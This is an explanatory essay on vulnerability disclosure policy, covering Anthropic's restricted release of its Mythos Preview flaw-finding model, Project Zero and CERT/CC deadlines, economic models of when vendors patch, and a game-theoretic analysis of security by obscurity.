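# Restricted access to dangerous AI capabilities and the repair of the flaws they expose

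## How flaws are found, reported and fixed, and who can be told

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a computer system that lets someone make the system do what its owner forbids, such as hand over data or run a stranger's program. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. Somebody able to fix it needs to know, but each further person who might help with the repair might also misuse the knowledge or let it slip to someone who will. Security researchers have argued about how many people to tell since at least the 1990s, and AI models that find flaws in bulk have added a second decision, about who may use the model. Both decisions depend partly on whether vendors and users repair flaws sooner when few people have the knowledge or when many do.

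The AI company Anthropic had to make both decisions in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with which the company had, by its own count, found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said that it did not plan a general release. It gave the model to a group that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and that *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put at roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic expected models of similar skill to reach people with no commitment to using them safely soon, and wanted defenders to start work before then. It publicly described a few of the flaws, one of which is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

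### The life of one flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for unusually careful security, and organisations use it to run firewalls. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in its code for 27 years. An attacker anywhere on the network could crash a machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the vendor has not yet released a fix, usually because the vendor does not know about it. Someone else may have found the flaw earlier and not reported it, in which case there would be no record of the discovery.

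The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988, divides the life of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it, and writing one can be a separate and harder job than finding the flaw. In the Linux kernel, for example, Mythos Preview had to chain several flaws together to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

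The finder then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that sells the software, or to the maintainer, the often unpaid developer who looks after an open-source project. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for example, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before it is reported, and Anthropic attaches a candidate patch if it has one. If the maintainer does not answer, Anthropic refers the matter to an outside coordinator. The report starts the protected period, the time before publication during which the vendor can prepare a fix. Anthropic set this period at 90 days for reports made in 2026.

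The maintainer now has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is compared with everything else waiting, and write and test a fix. The flaw is "patched" when the corrected version comes out. The OpenBSD maintainers had already patched their flaw when Anthropic made its announcement. A vendor normally publishes the patch with an advisory, a notice listing which versions have the flaw and what users should install.

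The flaw usually also receives a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2016-7613. The identifier lets an administrator see that an advisory, a news story and a warning from a scanning program all concern the same defect. According to CERT/CC, the vendor or the coordinator submits the record to CVE, which passes it to the public and to the National Vulnerability Database, an American government catalogue that then publishes its own entry. A count of CVE records therefore includes only publicly catalogued flaws, not those that their finders keep secret. A record can also exist for years while machines still run the faulty code.

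The date of a patch differs from the date of remediation because some machines are updated late or never. CERT/CC uses "remediation" narrowly, for developing and testing the fix, but the repair that matters to users also includes releasing and installing it. An OpenBSD firewall that nobody updates will still crash when a stranger connects to it, even after the fix is released. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap".

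Fixes take longer to reach users when the flawed software is a component of other programs. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to decode video. A fix in FFmpeg doesn't protect users of those programs until the programs' developers add it to their products and ship an update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, calls the time between the original fix and those updates the "upstream patch gap".

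A patch also reveals information about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Project Zero (2019) therefore treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. Releasing a patch protects the users who install it, but from the same day attackers can use it to work out how to attack those who have not.

### Who can be told

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the finder as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". Finders differ widely in whom they end up telling.

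Some people who find flaws tell nobody. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure* points out that government researchers and criminals both invest in exploits, keep them secret and hope they keep working for a long time. The flaw then stays open until someone else finds it or an attack reveals it.

Others tell only the vendor. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that OpenAI reports flaws privately and by default leaves the timeline open-ended. If the finder sets no date, the vendor decides whether and when the public hears of the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder usually tells the vendor privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline.

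A closed group is attractive when several organisations have to ship the same fix. Linux is the standard example, because many separate distributions package the same kernel. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the distributions over a flaw known as Dirty Frag, to give them time to prepare patches together. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, outsiders who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. On that account, the embargo failed without a leak from the group. Project Zero by default refuses requests to share its reports with affected third parties. It says it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patch releases and inconsistent rules about who gets in, though it gives no figures.

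Knowledge of a flaw is also for sale. A firm can buy it and warn its paying subscribers before everyone else hears, and economists have modelled such a firm as an "information intermediary". A single buyer can pay for exclusive knowledge, and the price may then depend on the vendor never finding out. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, instead pays researchers for flaws and reports them to the vendor with a deadline for fixing them. The deadline is generally 120 days, or 30 to 90 if an earlier patch failed to close the hole, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

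The finder may report the flaw to a government. French law has encouraged this since 2016 by protecting finders who act in good faith and report only to ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. A government that receives a report can forward the flaw to the vendor or keep it for its own spies.

The finder can instead publish the details immediately, which is called full disclosure. The vendor, users and attackers then all learn of the flaw at the same time.

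How much to tell is a separate choice from whom to tell. Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls, but no technical detail. In April 2026 Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of the flaws still waiting for a patch. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a text, but nobody can practically recover the text from it. The company can later use the hash to prove what it knew and when. Project Zero eventually publishes far more detail, including proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. It argues that in almost all cases an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use that code.

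### Restricting a finding and restricting a tool

"Restricted access" can mean that only chosen parties know about a particular flaw, or that only chosen parties may use a tool that finds flaws. The two restrictions work differently, so evidence about the first does not necessarily apply to the second.

Keeping a finding quiet keeps one flaw secret, but outsiders can still look for it with whatever means they have. Withholding a model makes their searches slower or more expensive across all software, including code in which nobody has yet found a flaw. It does not hide any particular flaw, which another model or a patient human may still find.

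A coordinated report normally sets a date on which secrecy about the flaw ends, whereas a restriction on a tool lasts until the developer decides to end it or a rival releases something comparable. A developer can also withdraw access to a model that runs on its own or its partners' servers, but a person who has learned of a flaw can't be made to forget it.

Project Glasswing at first gave the model only to partners and required them to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic lifted the restriction on sharing findings but kept the one on access to the model. Quartz (2026) reported that the new terms let partners pass findings and code to regulators, open-source maintainers and the general public, provided they followed the norms of responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* connects the change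 with financial regulators, who had privately objected to keeping findings inside a programme that excluded most of them.

A maintainer can also benefit from a tool without using it. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, and it knew that 629 of the flaws had a patch. Access can also come in levels. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work and meet fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers do.

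### From the mailing lists to the 90-day deadline

Private reporting came under strain because it depended on the vendor's goodwill. If the finder promised silence until a fix appeared, a vendor that did nothing faced no public consequences. Google's researchers let vendors set the time frame for more than a decade before Project Zero, and by Project Zero's account many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team was defending its own deadlines when it recalled this, and it gave no count, but the same complaint had already led other researchers to go public in the 1990s. Finders who had lost patience posted the details of flaws to public mailing lists, of which Bugtraq was the best known. Administrators read the lists to protect their systems, but anyone who wanted to break into those systems could read them too.

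On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish earlier or later in special circumstances, such as attacks already under way. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, and that it said it aimed to balance the public's need to know with vendors' need for time. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period.

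A 90-day deadline became the convention, and Project Zero did the most to spread it. Smaller firms also adopted it. modzero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), for example, commits that security company to the same limit. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors.

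From 2021, the team waited 30 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details, to give users time to install it. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the team published the details on day 77, and if the vendor patched it on day 83, the team published them on day 113. If a vendor had no patch by day 90 and none was expected soon, the team published the details that day.

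In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter timetables. Project Zero no longer waits after a patch before publishing. It now publishes 90 days after the report, patched or not, and will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. A patch released on day 83 therefore gives users a week to install it before publication, instead of the month they used to have, while one released on day 47 gives them 43 days. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day period with 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic will still wait after a patch before it publishes the full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. Both organisations give much the same reason: when one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so flaws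 that once stayed secret for months may no longer do so. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins's objection that maintainers under this much pressure "are just going to burn out and give up".

### What secrecy gives and takes away

Both sides of that disagreement want the flaw repaired before an attacker uses it, but they differ over how secrecy affects the repair. If the flaw is kept secret, an attacker needs time and skill to find it alone, and the maintainer can use that time to write a fix and test it properly. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

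But secrecy also reduces the pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw. Customers cannot complain about a defect they have not heard of, so a busy vendor can leave the report in the queue. Secrecy also keeps out people who could help. Shostack + Friends Blog lists users who would test whether their own systems are exposed, security software makers who would write a detector for the attack, and academics who would use the exploit to test new defences. They all need to know about the flaw first, but a published description that helps them also helps attackers.

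Restricting a tool involves a similar trade-off but affects different people. It keeps an easier way to find flaws from both attackers searching other people's code and developers outside the chosen group searching their own.

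## How a publication deadline changes when the vendor patches

A publication deadline gives the vendor a limited time to patch a flaw before it becomes public. Choosing the length of that period is partly an economic problem, because the vendor pays for the repair while its customers suffer most of the damage from a flaw that stays open. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this problem mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*.

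### Why the vendor waits too long

The model has two decision-makers. A "social planner", who stands for a body such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest, sets the protected period. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. The planner can't write the patch or order the vendor to hurry, so it can influence the vendor only through the publication date. It wants to minimise the total cost to society, which is the cost of making the patch plus users' losses from attacks. The vendor counts the whole cost of the patch but only the share of users' losses that it bears itself, for example through lost sales or a damaged reputation.

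A faster patch costs the vendor more. To finish within a week, the vendor has to take programmers off other work and test in a hurry, but with three months it can fit the repair into its ordinary schedule. In simplified notation, C(t) is the cost of producing a patch in t days. This cost falls more and more slowly as t grows, so a vendor saves a lot by taking three days instead of two, and almost nothing by taking 81 instead of 80. The saving from one further day is −C′(t), and L is the loss to users on each day without a patch.

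For society, waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it saves more than L, so the best patch date is when −C′(t) = L. The vendor bears only a fraction a of the users' losses, so it waits until −C′(t) = aL. Since the daily saving shrinks over time, it takes longer to fall to aL than to L, and even a careful, well-run vendor patches late. If the vendor bore all of the losses (a = 1), the two dates would be the same and a deadline would be unnecessary.

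Publication raises L, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. The vendor's share of the daily loss rises too, which gives it a reason to patch sooner. But its customers also lose more each day they go without a patch, so publication hurts the people the planner wants to protect. The planner does better if the vendor expects publication and patches just in time, because customers then avoid the higher losses. Arora and colleagues found that the planner does best by shortening the protected period to press the vendor to patch sooner, and that in some cases the vendor releases the patch on the day of publication.

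### A worked example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, patching a flaw in t days costs the vendor 900/t units. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 4 units a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

If nobody ever publishes, the vendor's own cost is 900/t + t/4, which is lowest on day 60, when 900/t² = 1/4. The patch then costs 15 and users lose 60, for a total cost to society of 75. That total would be lowest, at 60, on day 30, when 900/t² = 1.

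If the finder publishes at once, users lose 4 a day from the start, and the vendor bears 1 of that. The vendor's total cost if it patches on day t becomes 900/t + t, which is lowest on day 30, so it patches then. Day 30 would have been the best date for society without publication, but users have now lost 120 by then. Adding the patch's cost of 30 brings the total cost to society to 150, twice what it would have been if nobody had published.

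Now suppose that the finder sets a 30-day deadline. Until day 30 a further day of waiting costs the vendor only 1/4 and saves it at least 1, so it uses the whole period. After day 30 a further day would cost it 1 and save it less than 1. It therefore patches on day 30, before anyone has suffered the higher losses, and society pays 60. The same reasoning gives the result for other deadlines:

| Date of publication | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Cost to society |
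|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | day 30 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Day 15 | day 30 | 30 | 75 | 105 |
| Day 30 | day 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Day 45 | day 45 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Day 90 | day 60 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Never | day 60 | 15 | 60 | 75 |

The vendor patches no earlier under a 15-day deadline than under a 30-day one, because patching before day 30 is too expensive even when the flaw is public. The shorter deadline only gives attackers 15 more days to read about an unpatched flaw. A 90-day deadline has no effect, since the vendor would have patched on day 60 anyway.

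The best deadline also depends on how hard the flaw is to fix. Suppose the patch costs four times as much, 3,600/t. Without publication, the vendor would patch on day 120, at a cost to society of 150. With a 30-day deadline, it would patch on day 60, but the flaw would be public for the last 30 of those days and the cost to society would be 210. A 60-day deadline would be best for this flaw, with a cost of 120. A finder who knew how hard each repair was would set a different deadline for each flaw. In practice the vendor knows this much better than the finder does, and it will often claim that a repair is hard if that gets it more time. This is a reason to keep the same deadline for every vendor, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

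The threat of publication works only if publication would hurt the vendor enough. If users lost 2 a day after publication instead of 4, the vendor in the original example would let a 30-day deadline pass and patch on about day 42. Society would then lose about 76, slightly more than with no deadline.

### Patch quality, workarounds and several vendors

Vendors often object that a deadline forces them to release bad patches. To examine this objection, Arora and colleagues extended the model so that the vendor chooses the quality of the patch, and the share of users who install it depends on that quality. They found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch, because the vendor decides how to use the extra time according to its own costs and may start later instead of testing more. A very short deadline could still harm quality.

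In another extension, some users can protect themselves until the patch arrives by using a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature. They need to know about the flaw to do this, so publication benefits them, and the planner shortens the protected period. But the total cost to society can rise, because users with a workaround impose costs on those without one.

The worked example shows how users with a workaround can harm those without one. Suppose the finder publishes at once and a workaround removes half of the losses. Public losses fall from 4 to 2 a day, so the vendor is under half as much pressure and patches on about day 42, instead of day 30 as it would if nobody could use a workaround. Users without a workaround lose 2 a day throughout, so the delay raises their total loss from 60 to about 85, even though the total for society falls from 150 to about 106.

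In the worked example, the vendor always patches eventually, and only the date varies. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, allowed for a vendor that never patches. They compared telling only the vendor, telling the public at once, and mixed policies with a grace period. They found that when a flaw affects one vendor, the policy that minimizes the loss to society always results in a patch, while some of the policies then in use did not.

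Cavusoglu and his co-authors concluded, however, that the threat of publication was not what guaranteed a patch in their model. In some conditions the vendor would patch without a deadline, and setting one did not always make it patch. A deadline might fail if many customers disconnect the faulty product as soon as they read about the flaw, because the vendor then has fewer losses left to prevent and an expensive patch may no longer be worth making.

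Several vendors may share a flaw, for example when each has built the same component into its product. The coordinator of the repair must then set one publication date for all of them, because publishing the flaw for one vendor reveals it for the others. Cavusoglu and his co-authors found that the coordinator cannot always get a patch from every vendor. When it can, the best common deadline falls between the deadlines it would have set for each vendor alone. Customers of the fast vendor may therefore wait longer than necessary for a patch, and customers of the slow one get less protection than a date chosen for them would give.

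### Patch times before and after publication

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) tested whether real vendors respond to publication. It used records of flaws from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted the Bugtraq mailing list. Some flaws had become public before the vendor had a patch, and others had stayed secret while the vendor worked on one.

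The researchers estimated the instantaneous probability of a patch, which is the chance that a vendor that has not yet patched will do so at a given moment. Comparing average patch times for the two groups would have been misleading. A flaw that the vendor fixes in a week has little time to become public, so the secret group would contain many quick fixes for that reason alone. Publication multiplied the instantaneous probability of a patch by nearly two and a half. For example, if a vendor had a constant 2% chance of releasing its patch on any given day, it would take 50 days on average. If publication raised the chance to 5%, the average wait from then on would be 20 days.

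Vendors of open-source software patched faster than vendors of closed software, and vendors in general responded faster to severe flaws. They responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published, which suggests that response time depends on who publishes a flaw as well as on whether anyone does. The researchers repeated the analysis on a second public data set and got consistent results.

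The study was observational, however, so the published flaws were not chosen at random. A finder might publish because attacks had already begun, in which case the vendor would have hurried anyway. The statistical model can adjust for recorded differences such as severity, but not for everything the finder and the vendor knew. The data also come from a time when vendors had less practice in handling reports, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

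The study measured how vendors behave after publication, but a deadline works best when the vendor patches beforehand. A vendor that hurried to finish on day 44 of CERT/CC's 45-day period would be counted as having patched a secret flaw. Such cases make vendors look quicker before publication than they would be without a deadline, so the estimate may understate the effect of the whole deadline policy.

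### Project Zero's record

Project Zero has published more than most finders about how deadlines work in practice, and its rules have allowed for some of the problems in the worked example. Under the 90+30 policy, a vendor that could not finish in 90 days but would finish within 104 could ask for a 14-day grace period. Project Zero added the grace period after cases such as a monthly update that was due two days after the deadline. For a patch released on day 100, the policy, introduced in Willis (2021), moved publication from the same day to day 120.

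Project Zero gave vendors 7 days, with a possible 3 more, to patch a flaw that attackers were already using. Under the model, a shorter deadline makes sense in this case because secrecy prevents few losses when attackers already have the flaw, and users gain more from a warning. If a vendor announced that it would not fix a flaw, the team published the details immediately.

Vendors have mostly met these terms. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015, when Project Zero introduced the grace period, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, without a patch. Vendors fixed about one flaw in eight in the two weeks after day 90, as one would expect if many of them were working towards the deadline and not just to their own schedule.

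Schoen (2022), a member of the team, found that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019, 54 days for those reported in 2020 and 52 days for those reported in 2021. Over the three years, the Linux kernel developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109, though Oracle's average covered only seven flaws. Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the team's researchers chose their own targets, so an average could fall because the researchers had switched to quicker vendors.

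In open-source web browsers, anyone can see when the developers add a fix to the public code and when they ship it to users. Across 75 flaws, the developers took an average of 8.8 days to publish a fix in the code and another 37.3 days to release it. In WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, the second stage took 61.1 days. Most of the delay thus came after developers had written the fix, while attackers could read it in the public code. Schoen similarly suspected that Microsoft's long average came from releasing updates once a month. A deadline can shorten this kind of delay without making programmers work faster, if it persuades the vendor to release more often.

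Project Zero reports changes at two unnamed vendors. It says that one doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the team's policy, and that the other became 40% faster at responding to flaws in the same product over seven years. These comparisons support the theory, but vendors were improving for other reasons at the same time. Every report in Schoen's figures also carried a deadline, so there is no group of similar flaws without deadlines for comparison.

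Vendors may also have patched some flaws faster by delaying work on other people's reports. Project Zero says it understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. The model of Arora, Telang and Xu includes only one flaw, so a faster patch is a gain. A vendor with a fixed number of programmers and a queue of reports may instead be fixing one flaw sooner and several others later. Project Zero hoped that if more finders set deadlines, vendors would hire enough people to meet them all, but that is harder for overloaded volunteer maintainers to do.

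More recent figures come from the public tables that the team started when it began announcing reports early. The counts below use the fix times in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*. They include only reports whose 90 days had run out, because including newer ones would bias the counts toward quick fixes. The columns for 30, 60 and 90 days are cumulative.

| Reports made in | Number | Fixed within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Later or still unfixed |
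|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 2025 | 38 | 3 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| January–early August 2026 | 46 | 15 | 21 | 37 | 9 |

The 2025 and 2026 reports cover different products, which may explain why vendors appear to have become much faster in 2026. Twelve of the 2025 reports concerned Microsoft Windows, and each took between 75 and 103 days to fix. The 2026 group contains one Windows report and four in FreeType, an open-source program for drawing text, whose maintainers fixed each one within four days. A deadline set by a team in the vendor's own company evidently doesn't guarantee a patch. Of the six reports that were overdue on 3 November 2026, five concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and two of those five had been open for 231 days.

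### Early notice and shorter deadlines

The early announcements are meant to put pressure on vendors without giving attackers the details. Willis said the main aim was to help companies that build a flawed component into their own products, who would learn that a fix was coming and could press the component's vendor about it. He admitted that a vendor whose software isn't built into other companies' products might get only unwelcome attention, but thought such vendors now received a minority of the team's reports. Big Sleep, a flaw-finding project that Google DeepMind runs with Project Zero, adopted the same practice.

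In the model, an early notice increases the vendor's losses from delay while leaving users' losses nearly unchanged. That would be better than a deadline that works by exposing users, provided the notice doesn't help attackers. Willis was confident in July 2025 that it doesn't, because it contains nothing that would materially help someone find the flaw, but it does indicate where to look. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero listed 25 unfixed flaws in Apple's image codecs, the code that turns an image file into a picture. This is a weak hint for a human researcher, since everyone expects flaws in such code, but someone with an AI model that can search a whole component cheaply might find it more useful. The trial has no comparison group, so the tables can't show how much the notices have sped up repairs.

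Deadlines are also getting shorter, because Project Zero and Anthropic expect AI to reduce how long flaws stay secret. Project Zero will lower its limit to 60 days and then to 30, and vendors would have to patch faster to meet it. In the table above, fewer than half of the 2026 reports had a fix within 60 days, and only a third had one within 30.

In the worked example, faster discovery of secret flaws is not enough to justify a shorter deadline. If AI doubled the losses from a secret flaw, from 1 to 2 a day, because more attackers found it independently, society would want the patch on about day 21. But the vendor would still lose 1 a day once the flaw was public, so it would still patch on day 30. A 21-day deadline would expose users to a published flaw for nine days without getting them the patch any sooner. The best deadline stays at 30 days unless patching becomes cheaper. If AI also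 halved the cost of a patch, the vendor would patch on about day 21 under threat of publication, and a deadline of about 21 days would be right.

The case for a 30-day deadline depends on how quickly vendors can repair flaws as well as how quickly others can find them. The browser figures suggest that some vendors could release fixes sooner, because the code was ready weeks before users received it. The 2026 table suggests the same of Samsung, which fixed five flaws on 6 October that Project Zero had reported on four dates between 21 July and 3 August, presumably because its next update was due that day. A company can change its release schedule if it has to, but a volunteer maintainer with no schedule and too many reports has less room to speed up.

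### Attacks after publication

Faster patches would not be worth having if publication led to many more attacks. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) studied this with records from honeypots, decoy computers that researchers connect to a network to see who attacks them. On average, flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined after a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell after it patched one that was already public.

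The jump in attacks makes sense if attackers learn about flaws from patches. It also complicates the choice between publishing and waiting, because the vendor's patch reveals the flaw even if the finder publishes nothing. However, honeypots are decoys, so they miss attacks aimed at chosen victims. An attacker who has paid for a secret flaw has good reason not to use it on random machines, so the low figure for secret flaws probably leaves out some of the most damaging attacks.

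In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used alerts from real firms' security systems to compare flaws whose finders had published everything at once with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, attacks spread faster from firm to firm, and more firms were attacked. The total number of attacks did not change, but timing still matters because no user has the patch when an attack comes before its release. The effect was greater in periods when finders were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of busy defenders. AI models that report flaws by the thousand could make such periods normal.

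The largest increase appears in *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012), which searched data from 11 million computers running security software and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public. After publication, the volume of attacks using them rose by as much as 100,000 times. Working exploits for these flaws already existed, so the increase for an ordinary flaw is likely to be smaller. But the finding supports the model's assumption that users lose more once a flaw is public, and suggests that the increase can be far greater than the fourfold one in the worked example.

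None of the three studies examined deadlines themselves, and most reports that carry a deadline never lead to the situation that Mitra and Ransbotham studied, because the vendor patches first. Publication then endangers only those who have not installed the patch. The deadline adds danger only for users of the few products whose vendors miss it. Project Zero argues that even in those cases the short-term effect on attackers is neutral. It says that its reports usually describe one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found a different flaw instead. It also says that attackers have not reused reports published before a patch noticeably more than those published after one, but it gives no figures.

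This argument assumes that turning a published description into an exploit is difficult. Project Zero last updated it in July 2025, before AI models could turn a patch into a working exploit within half an hour, as The Decoder has reported. If a published description now saves an unskilled attacker most of the effort, missed deadlines harm users more than they used to, and the share of vendors that miss them matters more.

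In the worked example, a 30-day deadline saves society 15 on each ordinary flaw, by lowering the cost from 75 to 60, but loses 60 on each flaw that is four times as expensive to fix, by raising the cost from 150 to 210. By this rough estimate, the deadline is worth having only if ordinary flaws outnumber difficult ones by more than four to one. With 90 days and a grace period, vendors met Project Zero's terms about 31 times for every time they failed. At 2026 speeds, they would miss a 30-day deadline about twice for every time they met it, so they will need to become much faster before the change planned for 2028 takes effect.

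## Who looks for flaws when a system is hard to examine

A deadline can speed up the repair of a flaw only if someone reports the flaw to the vendor, and a criminal who finds it first won't. Repair therefore also depends on who looks for flaws, which a vendor influences by making its product easy or hard to examine. It can publish the source code and pay outsiders for the flaws they find, or hide the design and threaten to sue people who take the product apart.

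Security researchers call it "security by obscurity" when a vendor hides how a system works in order to protect it. Most of them think this makes the system less safe.

### From Kerckhoffs to the present consensus

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) traces this view back at least to 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, a short secret that the users can change, has to stay hidden. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army changes the key and keeps using the same design.

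Kerckhoffs told designers to build systems that stay safe even when the enemy knows how they work. Modern writers go further, because software nearly always contains flaws that its designers missed. Steven Bellovin and Randy Bush, whom Park and Park quote, wrote in 2002 that hiding such flaws makes repair less likely and attacks more likely. Outsiders who can study a system find flaws the vendor overlooked. Bruce Schneier wrote in 2004 that before people routinely published flaws, software companies denied that they existed and didn't bother to fix them.

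Many people outside the field have the opposite intuition, that openness helps attackers. Park and Park accept that this is partly true, but describe the consensus as a judgement that the benefits of openness are much larger. Vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy, such as keeping their designs from competitors. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) observed that obscurity remained common even though the whole field professed to follow Kerckhoffs. One example was digital rights management, software that limits what customers can do with films, music and other digital content. It has to protect the content from the same people who use it.

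The consensus rests mostly on experience. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical test, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if its vendor had opened it. They instead built a mathematical model of one argument for the consensus, which is that malicious people learn of a hidden system's flaws long before most defenders do.

### The search game

In the model, honest searchers report the flaws they find so that the vendor can fix them, and malicious searchers exploit them or sell them to someone who will. Each searcher chooses one system to examine, or none. An open system costs nothing to examine. A closed one has a cost, *k*, which includes the work of reconstructing a hidden design and the legal risk if the vendor is known to sue researchers.

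Whoever finds a flaw first gets a reward, and skill improves the odds. If searcher *i* has skill *sᵢ*, and *w* is a weight that rises with skill, the chance that *i* is first among *n* people examining the same system is

*w(sᵢ)* / (*w(s₁)* + … + *w(sₙ)*).

A searcher with weight 2 who competes against two people with weight 1 is therefore first 50% of the time, and someone who searches alone is always first. Park and Park give honest and malicious searchers the same spread of skill, so any difference in how the two groups behave comes from their rewards.

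Malicious searchers usually stand to gain more than honest ones. An honest searcher may receive a bounty, some professional reputation and the satisfaction of helping, but a good flaw can sell for what one hacker called "life-changing money". Another, who now reports flaws, admitted that ten or fifteen years earlier they would have taken every dollar on offer. Because the same person might either report a flaw or exploit it, Park and Park also describe a version of their game in which everyone decides what to do after finding a flaw. They prove that it reduces to the original as long as very high rewards come disproportionately from exploitation.

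### A case with two searchers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two equally skilled searchers each choose between examining an open system and a closed one. Each searcher has a 20% chance of being malicious, and neither knows whether the other is. Finding a flaw first is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 3 to an honest one. Examining the closed system reduces a searcher's payoff by 2.

In equilibrium, when neither searcher could do better by choosing differently, malicious searchers examine the closed system and honest ones examine the open system. A searcher at the closed system has a rival there only if the other person is malicious, so the chance of being first is 90% (80% alone, plus half of the remaining 20%). At the open system, a rival is present 80% of the time, so the chance is 60%. Choosing the closed system raises the chance by 30 percentage points. That increase is worth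 3 to a malicious searcher, more than the cost of 2, but only 0.9 to an honest one.

A malicious searcher therefore finds the closed system's flaw first whenever at least one of the two people is malicious, which happens 36% of the time. An honest searcher never does. If both systems had been open and each person had picked one at random, an honest searcher would have been first in any given system 60% of the time and a malicious one 15%. The same calculation for other costs gives the following results:

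| Cost of examining the closed system | Closed: honest searcher first | Closed: malicious searcher first | Closed: nobody looks | Open: malicious searcher first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 19% | 81% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Even a small cost of examining the closed system deters most honest searchers. At a cost of 0.5, only one in six of them still examines it, while every malicious searcher does. Malicious searchers start to give up at a cost of 4, and by 6 all of them have. Obscurity then works, because nobody finds the flaw. The vendor does worst when its product is only moderately hard to examine.

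In Park and Park's own two-person game, where skill varies, the closed system is more dangerous if the reward for malicious use of a flaw is at least twice the cost of searching for one. This comparison covers only cases in which somebody finds a flaw. Park and Park doubt that search costs are often high enough to deter everybody, because people have long found flaws in proprietary products.

### The main theorem and its conditions

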